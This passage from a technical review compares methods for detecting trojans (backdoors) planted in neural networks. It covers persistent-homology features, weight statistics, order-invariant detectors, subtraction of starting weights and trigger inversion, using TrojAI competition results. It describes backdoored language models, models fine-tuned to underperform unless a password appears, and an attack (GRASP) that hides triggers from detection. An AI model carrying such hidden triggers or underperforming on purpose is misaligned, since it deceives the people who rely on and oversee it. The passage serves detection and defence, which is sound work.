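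| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | part of Round 1 | 0.69 | not reported | 0.63 |

The topological detector had the highest AUC in every row except the tie on the label-consistent attack, which adds triggers to training images without changing their labels. But the test sets were small. Each run used 80% of the models for training and 20% for testing, so a set of 120 left 24 test models. The results are averages over five runs, though.

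The detector did worse on the TrojAI models, especially DenseNet121, where it classified 62% of the models correctly, compared with 63% for ULP. Zheng and colleagues used the published models rather than NIST's hidden test set, and left out InceptionV3, the third design in the round. Reese and colleagues describe the detector in the program's final report but don't give a competition score for it.

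### Does the topology add anything?

The comparison with Corr should show whether pieces and loops contain information that simpler summaries of the correlations lack. Zheng and colleagues conclude that inspecting the correlation matrix directly cannot capture the shortcuts.

However, Corr uses only eight numbers from the matrix: the five largest singular values, and the Frobenius norm after applying each of three cutoffs to the entries. The experiment therefore shows that 12 topological numbers usually work better than these eight. It doesn't show that a classifier given the full matrix would fail, although such a classifier would probably overfit, with about 100 training networks and over a million correlations in each.

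The average death time, one of the main topological features, can be explained simply without topology. The links that join pieces form the network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every neuron. The average death time is the average length of the links in this tree. A fairer baseline would include this number. Any improvement over that baseline would have to come from the loops or from other details of how the pieces merge.

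Corr also scored perfectly on the label-consistent attack, so topology wasn't needed to tell the clean and trojaned networks apart. The trojan may have caused the difference between the networks, since the attack put a trigger in all four corners of the image. But a difference in training could have the same effect, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two causes.

### A partial replication with eight attacks

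Few researchers have retested the method since 2021. The most useful retest is by Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, who trained 70 clean ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and 70 for each of eight attacks. They measured the average persistence of the five most persistent loops. They didn't build a detector, but their means and standard deviations give a rough AUC for this one feature if the values are normally distributed:

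| Attack | Persistence | Approximate AUC | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | – | 91.5% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.108 | 0.58 | 90.4% |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 0.119 | 0.70 | 90.6% |
| PhysicalBA (patch that survives changes to the image) | 0.127 | 0.77 | 93.5% |
| Refool (reflection) | 0.138 | 0.80 | 91.0% |
| ISSBA (faint pattern, different for each image) | 0.155 | 0.94 | 94.4% |
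| IAD (pattern generated for each image) | 0.164 | 0.94 | 93.9% |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.176 | 0.97 | 91.2% |
| Label-consistent | 0.195 | 0.99 | 91.5% |

The results for BadNets and the label-consistent attack agree well with those of Zheng and colleagues, who reported AUCs of 0.97 and 1.00 for similar networks. This agreement supports the finding that such trojans produce more persistent loops.

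The signal was much weaker for WaNet and Blended. WaNet networks were hard to tell from clean ones even though the trigger worked 98.6% of the time, so a weak trojan can't be the reason. The warp's lack of a single location for early neurons to recognize can't fully explain it either, because ISSBA's faint pattern also lacks one and gave a strong signal.

The accuracy figures also suggest an artifact of how the networks were generated. The PhysicalBA, ISSBA and IAD networks were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the clean networks, a difference of many standard deviations. A trojan is unlikely to improve accuracy this much, so these networks were probably trained differently, which could partly explain their persistence. This explanation is less likely for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, where accuracy was nearly the same as in the clean networks.

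Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied language models in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, treating each input, rather than each neuron, as a point. Two of the models were fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and their activations had a different shape with and without it. This comparison requires the password, and it is between inputs to the same model rather than between clean and trojaned models.

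In a related test on prompts with hidden instructions, Fay and colleagues' topological features perfectly separated clean inputs from attacked ones. But each example combined 4,096 inputs, while a simple linear classifier was at least 99.5% accurate on single inputs.

### Loops without a trojan

Persistent loops can also appear in networks without a trojan, as Zheng and colleagues show with a small theoretical example. They construct a clean and a trojaned network, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. An input's horizontal position, left or right, determines its correct class, and its vertical position shows whether the trigger is present. The clean network uses only the horizontal position, while the trojaned one outputs the opposite class when the trigger is present.

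The first layer of the trojaned network has one neuron each for left, right, up and down. The second has one neuron for each combination, such as left and up. Each combination neuron has a correlation of about 0.58 with the two neurons it combines, so the eight neurons form a ring at a distance of 0.42. The ring fills in at a distance of 1.33, when the combination neurons link to each other, so its persistence is 0.91. The clean network has no lasting loop.

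Zheng and colleagues state that the bottleneck distance between the two sets of loops is at least 0.9. This distance measures how far births and deaths must move to turn one set into the other. By their definition, it is actually about 0.46, half the ring's persistence, because the birth and death can both move to their midpoint, but the two networks still differ clearly.

However, the ring contains no shortcut, since all its links join neighboring layers. The ring appears because the network combines two features, and a clean network would have the same ring if its task required combining them.

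Dolatabadi and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. They compared ordinary classifiers of face photographs with classifiers trained to avoid relying on gender. For all ten attributes they tested, including blonde hair and pale skin, the ordinary networks had more persistent loops on average (0.138 versus 0.088 for blonde hair). They interpret the loops as signs of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but unreliable cue. A trojan is one such shortcut, but a buyer who found persistent loops could not tell whether an attacker had caused them.

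The direction of the difference also depends on the network design. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained networks on "unlearnable" images, which contain faint patterns meant to prevent useful learning. All six kinds of pattern raised the average persistence of loops in ResNet-18, but in DenseNet-121 four lowered it and two raised it. A threshold or rule learned on one design might therefore fail on another, which is consistent with the weaker TrojAI result for DenseNet.

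### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues also prove that enough inputs give accurate estimates of the topological features. Suppose someone tests N networks with at most m neurons each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated births and deaths for every network are within a bottleneck distance of ε from their true values if the number of inputs is at least

16R⁶ (ln N + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

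In the simplest case, R is an upper limit on the product of any two activations, and r is a lower limit on every neuron's average squared activation. The proof first shows that each correlation is probably accurate. It then uses a standard stability result: if no distance changes by more than ε, the pieces and loops move by at most ε.

For one network with 1,496 neurons, R = r = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 28,000 inputs. Adding neurons barely increases this number, because m appears only in a logarithm. But a neuron that fires at full strength on a tenth of the inputs reduces r to 0.1, which multiplies the number of inputs required by 10,000.

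An error of 0.1 is also too large to be useful here, because the clean and BadNets networks in the retest by Dolatabadi and colleagues differed by only 0.077 in average persistence. Reducing ε to 0.02 raises the requirement to about 700,000 inputs, even with r = 1. The formula is a worst-case limit, and many fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that the detector's actual samples are large enough.

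The theorem also assumes that the inputs are independent samples from one distribution. Thousands of variants of a few images are not independent samples of ordinary images, so at best they give accurate features for variants of those images. The theorem guarantees that a large enough measured difference is unlikely to be sampling error, but not that a trojan changes the features.

### Cost and the choice of neurons

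Computation time rises quickly with the number of neurons because the number of possible triangles grows with its cube, reaching about 557 million for 1,496 neurons. Zheng and colleagues reduce the work by discarding links that appear after the last loop has vanished. The main calculations took an average of 28 seconds per network on one core of a machine with 250 GB of memory, and about two and a half minutes for the slowest network they list.

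Larger networks require choosing a subset of neurons. ResNet18's 4,800 convolution channels each produce a value at every position in the image. Even with one value per channel, the channels would form about 18 billion triangles.

A small sample of neurons may miss those that respond to the trigger. A larger sample generally gives each neuron closer neighbors, which lowers the average death time whether or not the network has a trojan. Comparisons between networks are therefore reliable only if the samples have the same size and come from corresponding layers.

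### Topology of the weight graph

A topological method can avoid the need for inputs by using the weights themselves as links. The best-known measure of this kind is neural persistence, which Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, examine in detail. It treats each layer as a graph that connects input neurons to output neurons. It divides the absolute value of each weight by the largest in the network, then keeps the strongest set of links that joins all the neurons without forming a loop. If the scaled weights of these links are w, the neural persistence is

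√(1 + Σ(1 − w)²)

For the earlier matrix A, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the scaled weights are 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 1. If A is the whole network, the three strongest links join all four neurons, and the measure is √(1 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0), or about 1.10. For a network with several layers, the measure is the average of the layers' values, usually after adjusting each value for the layer's size.

Girrbach and colleagues found that in deep networks, neural persistence is roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights. The large weights in later layers were not arranged in any relevant pattern, so the graph added little. If the weights average about zero, their variance is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of weights. A trojan detector based on neural persistence would therefore probably perform much like one based on norms, and rescaling neurons could mislead it in the same way.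 Girrbach and colleagues also proposed a version that follows paths through the whole network, but they did not test either version on trojans.

Another disadvantage of methods based on weights is that they are hard to transfer between network designs, as *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) notes. *OCGEC* (2023) does detect trojans from a graph of the weights, but a neural network learns the features from clean models, so the results provide no evidence about persistent homology. Topology is used differently in trigger inversion, where *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* favors recovered triggers with simple shapes.

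## Weight-feature detectors in the TrojAI competition

Most TrojAI rounds came with dozens or hundreds of labeled models, so teams could compute many weight features and train a classifier to find the useful combinations. The team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built the broadest detector of this kind that Reese and colleagues describe.

### The ICSI features

ICSI computes global features, which summarize a whole layer, and local features, which summarize a single channel. Local features can detect a change to one filter that would be lost in the layer's average, but a layer with 32 filters produces 32 sets of numbers instead of one.

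The table lists the main features, with their values for the earlier matrix A, which has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5):

| Feature | Meaning | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Most extreme weights | 0 and 5 |
| Mean and median | Typical weight | 3 and 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the weights | 1.87 |
| Skewness | Asymmetry of their distribution | −0.69 |
| Kurtosis | Heaviness of its tails | 2.0 |
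| L1 norm | Sum of the absolute weights | 12 |
| Frobenius norm | Total size | 7.07 |
| Nuclear norm | Sum of the singular values | 8.94 |
| Rank | Number of independent rows | 2 |
| Stable rank | Squared Frobenius norm divided by squared spectral norm | 1.11 |
| Condition number | Largest singular value divided by the smallest | 3 |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the singular values share their total | 0.56 |

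The list also includes histograms of the weights, the entropy of their distribution and the largest singular values themselves.

Stable rank estimates how many directions matter in a matrix. It is close to 1 if one singular value dominates, and it equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are the same size. The ordinary rank is probably the least useful feature on the list, since trained weight matrices nearly always have the highest rank their shape allows.

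Multiplying a weight matrix by 2 doubles its norms, extremes and standard deviation but leaves its skewness, kurtosis, stable rank, condition number and spectral entropy unchanged. If one of the unchanged statistics separates clean from trojaned models, a uniform difference in the size of the weights can't be the reason.

ICSI feeds the features to gradient-boosted trees or a random forest. A decision tree sorts models with a series of tests, such as whether the kurtosis in the third layer is above 4. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the models and features. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can easily combine features with very different scales, such as a norm of 700 and an entropy of 0.5.

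Having many features and few models is still a problem. Suppose a network has 200 weight tensors and the detector computes 20 features for each, or 4,000 in total. If all of them were useless and independent, the best one would have an AUC of about 0.7 by chance on 120 labeled models, and about 0.8 on 48. The classifier has to distinguish these chance results from real signals.

### ICSI's scores

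Reese and colleagues report ICSI's scores for seven rounds, numbered 12 to 18. They call the last two only "Malware Detection II" and "III", but the order of the datasets suggests that these are the Android round of November 2023 and the network-traffic round of February 2024. The sizes and times per model below are their totals divided by the number of models, assuming the times cover the test set.

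| Round | Labeled models | Average size of a model | AUC | Cross-entropy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.64 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 238 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 222 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.23 | 3 |
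| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.11 | 6 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.97 | 11 |

The PDF models are small networks with two to seven layers that use 135 properties of a file, such as its page count, to decide whether it is malicious. To plant a trojan, the makers chose between 3 and 30 of the most influential properties and set them to unusually common or rare values in some of the harmless training files, without changing the labels. An excess of training examples with the target label therefore can't explain ICSI's score of 0.99, though it might explain scores on ordinary poisoned image classifiers.

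For the Android round, the makers tried existing detectors beforehand because they wanted the task to be difficult. The best one, which used gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against one of the attacks. ICSI's detector, which used weight statistics, nevertheless scored 0.99 in the competition.

The drop in AUC to 0.72 on network traffic has at least two possible causes. The makers used ResNets instead of small networks, and they released only 48 labeled models. The test set also had only 48 models, so the AUC could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction.

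Other teams struggled with the later malware rounds too. In March 2024, NIST repeated the network-traffic task with 384 labeled models. Only one team passed the threshold, even though the evaluators had already relaxed it, and that team's three qualifying detectors averaged an AUC of 0.81. In August 2024, the models identified the packing software used to disguise Windows malware, and the five best detectors averaged an AUC of 0.72.

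Model size alone doesn't explain which rounds were hard for ICSI. The question-answering models are the largest in the table, yet the detector scored 0.95 on them. Reese and colleagues don't break the scores down by feature, so it is unclear whether the detector relied on norms, singular values or a simple feature such as the largest weight in one layer.

### Why AUC and cross-entropy disagree

ICSI's cross-entropy on network traffic is 0.97, much worse than the 0.69 of a detector that always answers 0.5, even though ICSI's scores contain some information (AUC 0.72). Reese and colleagues attribute such results to occasional highly confident mistakes, because cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence and AUC does not.

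Teams could therefore improve their cross-entropy without getting much better at separating the models. In the image-classification round of September 2022, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

In the PDF round, another team gave every model a trojan probability of either 0 or 0.92. This submission had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. If half of the 120 test models had trojans, both scores exactly match a detector that flagged all 60 trojaned models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. This approach was risky, because giving a single trojaned model a probability of 0 would have made the cross-entropy infinite. Two submissions later, the same team used a wider range of probabilities. Its AUC rose to 0.992, the highest in the round, but its cross-entropy worsened to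 0.244.

Some of ICSI's pairs of scores may also come from two different submissions. Its AUC of 0.99 and cross-entropy of 0.15 for the PDF round match the round's highest AUC and lowest cross-entropy after rounding. The question-answering scores are even harder to attribute to one submission. If half the models have trojans, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 has a cross-entropy of at least 0.10, even with the best possible probabilities. The reported 0.09 is possible only if rounding is as favorable as it can be and the errors follow an unlikely pattern. The AUCs are probably real, but a buyer shouldn't assume that one version of the detector achieved both scores.

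### Histograms and automatic features

Perspecta-IUB, a team from the contractor Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington, used a shorter list of features. For each weight tensor, its detector computes the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, as well as histograms of the weights and of their absolute values. A histogram can reveal a small cluster of unusual weights that barely changes the mean or standard deviation. For convolution layers, the detector also flattens the tensor into a matrix and records the largest singular values.

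The team tried an ordinary small neural network and two time-series classifiers, InceptionTime and ROCKET. Both time-series classifiers slide short filters along a sequence of numbers. InceptionTime learns filters of several lengths, while ROCKET uses random filters and trains only a linear classifier on the results, which is much faster. Such filters suit histograms because neighboring bins are related. Reese and colleagues give no scores for the individual combinations in their description of the detector.

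Another competition entry, whose code is public, learns its features from the data. It flattens every layer and applies Kernel PCA separately to each network architecture. Kernel PCA reduces thousands of weights to a few numbers that capture the main differences between models, and it can capture nonlinear patterns as well as linear ones. FastICA then finds combinations of these numbers that are as independent as possible, and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, classifies the model.

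This entry compares weights position by position, so reordering the neurons could cause errors. Reordering wouldn't affect ICSI's layer features, but it could affect the channel features if the classifier requires the channels in a fixed order.

### SRI's order-invariant networks

SRI International tried three versions of a detector that ignores the order of the neurons. The simplest describes each layer with 100-bin histograms of its weights and of what SRI calls eigenvalues, presumably singular values. It processes every layer in the same way and pools the results, so it also ignores the order of the layers.

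This lets the detector handle architectures with different numbers of layers. But the detector then can't distinguish an anomaly in the final layer from one in the first, so it can't learn that one matters more than the other.

A second version reads the raw weights. One of its building blocks multiplies a weight matrix X by itself in the form

X Xᵀ X

Reordering the rows or columns of X reorders those of the result in the same way, so the average of the result's entries stays the same. The product also cubes the singular values. For the matrix A, 6.71 and 2.24 become about 302 and 11, so the largest stands out more. A detector that stacks such steps with ordinary trainable layers can learn its own summaries of the spectrum. However, the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights don't fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so SRI tested this version only on the small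 PDF models.

A third version uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error on given inputs. SRI computes them on inputs that contain possible triggers and again summarizes them in histograms. These are the AUCs of all three:

| Round | Weight histograms | Raw weights | Gradients on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | – | – |
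| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | – | 0.90 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | – | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.98 | – | – |

The histogram version's scores varied widely, and its cross-entropy of 0.75 on image classification was worse than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order of layers may be too strong an assumption and that the histograms may discard too much information.

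They also take the improvement from 0.67 to 0.80 on the PDF models as a sign that learned features can beat some hand-designed ones. The learned features did beat SRI's histograms, but ICSI's hand-designed features scored 0.99 in the same round, possibly because they include the exact extremes of each layer, which a histogram only approximates. A classifier with separate features for each layer could also learn which layer matters.

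The gradient version did better than histograms in both rounds where SRI tried both, but it doesn't test the weights alone. It also needs inputs with candidate triggers, some of which must be close enough to the real trigger to provoke a reaction. This may be why it failed on object detection in February 2023. Reese and colleagues also mention that the many types of trigger in that round may have left inconsistent traces in the weights.

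### Object detection with spare capacity

The February 2023 round was meant to test whether a trojan is harder to find in a model with spare capacity. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, announced that the round's models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* names the August 2022 round, which used COCO, as the comparison.

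An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. The triggers in this round could change a label, delete a box, move it or add a false one. Some triggers worked only with the right shape, color, texture or position. Some clean models also had ineffective triggers in their training images, so a trojan detector couldn't treat a model as trojaned just because it had been trained on such patterns.

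The scores of weight-based detectors dropped sharply. An ICSI submission had an AUC of 0.94 in August 2022, but the team's weight features reached only 0.75 in February 2023. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues, which works on raw weights, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The best trigger-inversion score fell only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93.

This pattern fits the idea that spare capacity hides a trojan from weight analysis, but too much else changed between the rounds to be sure. The number of network designs rose from two to three, and the images came from a mixture of artificial street scenes and aerial photographs instead of a single source. The number of labeled models fell from 144 to 121, or from about 72 per design to 40. Reese and colleagues note that the uniform models of August 2022 favored detectors trained on other models. A fair test of spare capacity would keep the designs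 and the number of labeled models the same and vary only the difficulty of the task.

SRI used a different method from ICSI and did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.76. Its detector ran candidate triggers through each model and counted how often the model misclassified objects of one class as another. Like the gradient version, this method needs inputs.

### Accuracy compared with trigger inversion

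Trigger inversion starts with ordinary inputs and a suspected target class. It adds a pattern to the inputs, measures the model's score for the target class, and uses gradients to adjust the pattern to raise that score, usually while keeping the pattern small. The search repeats this for other classes. If a small pattern causes the model to assign many different inputs to one class, it may be the trigger.

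Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. The table compares the best AUC they list for ICSI's or SRI's weight features with the best one for trigger inversion:

| Round | Weight features | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
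| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger inversion beat hand-designed weight features by 0.08 to 0.18 in the first four rounds, but this does not show that it beats all weight-based detectors. In the September 2022 image round, the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for inversion.

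The two malware rounds are weaker evidence, because SRI's method there may not have reconstructed triggers. Reese and colleagues also credit trigger inversion with perfect AUCs in the two reinforcement learning rounds of 2023, although they say SRI's method for such models doesn't explicitly invert a trigger. The method measures how a small change in the agent's observations would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, a clean agent showed a learned aversion to lava and the trojaned agent didn't.

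The quality of the search also matters a lot. In the image-classification round of August 2020, Purdue University's inversion method had an AUC of 0.91 and a cross-entropy of 0.34. Indiana University Bloomington's had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the cross-entropy of always answering 0.5. The gap between these two methods is larger than the gap between inversion and weight features in any round in the table.

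### What each method costs

A trained weight detector is usually fast. ICSI's detector took 3 to 12 seconds per model in six of its seven rounds. At 6 seconds each, a site could check 1,000 models in less than two hours.

Trigger inversion requires a new search for every model. This search is especially slow for object detectors because there are so many possible objects, positions and target classes. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the 10 minutes the competition allowed. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes, limiting the trigger to polygons and dropping boxes that didn't respond. At 300 seconds per model, scanning 1,000 models would take about 83 hours.

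But weight analysis isn't always faster. In the February 2023 round, ICSI took 34 hours, or about 11 minutes per model, to compute many features and the singular values of many tensors. ODSCAN was probably faster as well as more accurate.

Most of the work in weight analysis comes earlier, in training the labeled models. Trigger inversion can work on a single model with a few clean inputs, although some versions also use labeled models to evaluate the patterns they find. One of SRI's methods gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of labeled models.

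A norm can also be useful without a large reference set. One TrojAI method trains several "student" networks to imitate the model under test and compares their L1 norms with the original's. If the original has a trojan, the norms differ enough for a statistical test to detect. Reese and colleagues count this among the program's most successful methods when data is scarce. Training the students takes more computation than calculating a norm, and it normally requires inputs.

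### Does the result prove that a trojan exists?

A weight detector returns only the probability that a model has a trojan. It doesn't identify the trigger, the target class or the attacker's goal, so a buyer has little evidence to show a seller who denies that the trojan exists.

The buyer can test an inverted trigger by adding it to new inputs and counting how often the model gives the target output. They can also use it to repair the model. Researchers at Purdue retrained language models using triggers recovered by a method called DBS and cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

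A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because clean models also have patterns that fool them. In object detectors, these natural patches can succeed more than half the time, and the patches that ODSCAN recovers from trojaned models often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart by success rate alone.

Ex-Ray, another method from Purdue, compares the effect of a recovered pattern on the network's neurons with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If a pattern makes a cat look like a dog by adding normal features of dogs, Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

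Inversion also misses some trojans. It works best with small, fixed triggers, so it can miss a color filter applied to the whole image. The Indiana University team also developed GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds near the trigger so that a gradient search no longer finds it.

Perspecta-IUB proposes using a quick weight test to select suspicious models, then trigger inversion to confirm the result. This would avoid most of the slow trigger inversion runs when few models look suspicious. However, trojaned models that the weight test misses would never reach the second stage, so the threshold for suspicion would have to be low. In a round like February 2023, with an AUC of 0.75, a low threshold would also send many clean models to trigger inversion.

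### Language models

In the first round with large language models, in April 2024, methods from Purdue and SRI both had a perfect AUC on the 12 test models. If half of those models had trojans, a detector that scored them at random would get a perfect AUC about once in 924 tries.

Purdue's BAIT and SRI's method did not examine weight statistics. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation. SRI's method looks for memorized sequences in a similar way. This was easy because the trojans' makers had trained the models on fixed triggers and fixed replies. For example, given "mercury", a trojaned model would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer".

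The makers then developed a subtler trojan for instruction-following models. When the trigger appears, the model answers the question correctly, then advertises an invented product. The advertisement depends on the question, and trojaned models wrote some that weren't in their training data, so there is no fixed reply for a method like BAIT to find.

The last language-model detection round, in October 2024, used instruction-tuned models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. It probably also used this kind of trojan. Reese and colleagues report that every detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. With 136 test models, an AUC just under 0.6 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

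Weight features had another handicap, because NIST released only 11 labeled models. A language model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices in each would give an ICSI-style detector about 4,500 features. If five of the 11 models had trojans, roughly 20 useless features would perfectly separate the trojaned models from the clean ones by chance, and the labeled models alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish those features from useful ones.

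## Controlled experiments on starting weights, neuron order, triggers and model size

TrojAI rounds differ in many ways at once, so a detector's score in one round rarely shows what made the trojans easy or hard to find. A few experiments changed one thing at a time. The most useful are by Huster and colleagues, who applied a linear classifier directly to the weights instead of designing features. Because this classifier requires no theory of what a trojan looks like, their results are also a baseline for norms, histograms and other hand-designed features.

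### Models with a common starting point

According to Reese and colleagues, trojans are much easier to detect if all the models in a round were fine-tuned from the same starting model. Fine-tuned copies stay close to the original, so a given weight keeps roughly the same role in every copy and a detector can compare it across models. In networks trained from different random weights, the neuron that responds to a red border might be number 12 in one network and number 57 in another, and a layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

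An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of 50 units, ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight by about 2 units, and a trojan moves one particular weight by 1 more. Among fine-tuned models, that weight alone has an AUC of 0.64, and a thousand independent weights like it would separate the two groups perfectly. Among models trained from random weights, the same shift of 1 is small compared with the variation of 50, so the single weight has an AUC of only 0.506. A thousand such weights together reach only 0.67, even if the trojan moves the same positions in every model.

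Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's makers trained models from random weights whenever they could, to get varied models and a harder test. They fine-tuned existing models for object detection and for all the large language model rounds. Trigger inversion worked better on the models trained from scratch, so the choice of starting weights also affects comparisons between trigger inversion and weight analysis.

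Huster and colleagues describe more fine-tuning than this. In the rounds they studied, from January 2022 to August 2023, all the vision and language models started from pretrained ones, and only the reinforcement learning models started from random weights. NIST's documentation for the September 2022 image classifiers, *image-classification-sep2022*, supports this account for that round, since it credits a software library with both the network designs and the pretrained models. The preference for random weights probably applies mainly to the earlier image rounds.

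A detector for one starting model may not suit another. The three LoRA detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues relied on different attention matrices. The Qwen detector gave most weight to the value matrix, while the Llama detector spread its weight over the query, key and output matrices.

### From millions of weights to 1,000

Huster and colleagues train a separate classifier for each network design. They leave out any tensor whose size varies between models, such as the final layer when models have different numbers of classes.

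The method then reduces the number of weights in two steps. It trains a classifier on each tensor separately, tests it on labeled models held back from training, and keeps the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC. Within those tensors, it computes the AUC of each weight and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A logistic regression combines these 1,000 weights.

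Without selecting tensors first, the largest ones would crowd out the rest. A language model might have a normalization layer with 64 weights and an embedding table with 20 million. Suppose there are 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, and every weight is independent of the others and useless for telling the two groups apart. The best of the 64 weights would have an AUC of about 0.74 by chance, and the best of the 20 million about 0.95. A useful weight in the small layer with an AUC of 0.85 would therefore rank below thousands of useless ones. Selecting tensors raised the AUC from 0.91 to 0.97 on question answering (August 2023) and from 0.82 to 0.89 on reinforcement learning (August 2023). In the other rounds it changed the AUC by 0.02 or less.

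Some rounds have only about 40 labeled models for each design, so a linear classifier that uses even 1,000 weights can fit any set of labels, including random ones. Huster and colleagues therefore penalize large coefficients and choose the strength of the penalty by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the labeled models.

### Where the gain from subtraction comes from

If the models share a starting model, the method subtracts its weights from theirs. On its own, this step changes nothing. Write T for a model's weights, R for those of the starting model, w for the classifier's coefficients and b for its intercept. The score after subtraction is

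w · (T − R) + b = w · T + (b − w · R)

The last bracket is the same number for every model, so a classifier trained on the original weights can reach the same scores with a different intercept. For example, if w = (2, −1), R = (5, 3) and b = 0.5, then w · R = 7, and changing the intercept to −6.5 has the same effect as subtracting R. The selection of weights doesn't change either, because subtracting the same constant from a weight in every model doesn't change how the models rank by that weight. As long as the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, the fitted classifier produces the same outputs.

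The gain comes from combining subtraction with normalization, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation. After subtraction, this number measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer, and it differs from model to model. Here is an invented example with one informative weight:

| Model | Typical change in the layer | Change in the weight | Change after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, lightly tuned | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
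| Clean, heavily tuned | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Trojaned, lightly tuned | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Trojaned, heavily tuned | 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

No cutoff on the raw change separates the two groups, because the value of 0.9 comes from a clean network and 0.7 from a trojaned one. After normalization, any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7 separates them.

Normalizing without subtraction would not help. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 50, the tuned layers have standard deviations of about 50.01 and 50.09, so every model is divided by nearly the same number. Subtraction also has to come before normalization, because subtracting a constant afterward would again change only the intercept.

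The measured gains fit this explanation. Adding subtraction to a classifier that already normalized the weights raised its AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on object detection (August 2022), from 0.97 to 0.99 on image classification (September 2022), and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering. But Huster and colleagues did not test subtraction without normalization, so the explanation depends on the algebra.

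Normalization also removes the effect of training the trojaned models for longer, if the extra training enlarged all the changes in a layer by the same factor. But longer training could also change some weights more than others, which normalization would not correct.

### Scores by round

Huster and colleagues ran the same method on every round, whereas most rival teams adapted theirs to each task. The table gives AUCs for the method with and without sorting, a step that discards the order of the weights, and for the best rival on the leaderboard:

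| Round | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Pretrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | Pretrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
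| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | Random | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The 0.99 score on image classification is strong for two reasons. Some clean models were trained on images with ineffective triggers, as in the February 2023 round. The number of classes also varied between models, up to about 130, so the method would have left out final layers of different sizes, and large row sums in those layers can't explain the score. But NIST drew the test models from the same distribution as the labeled ones, so the 0.99 applies only to models made that way.

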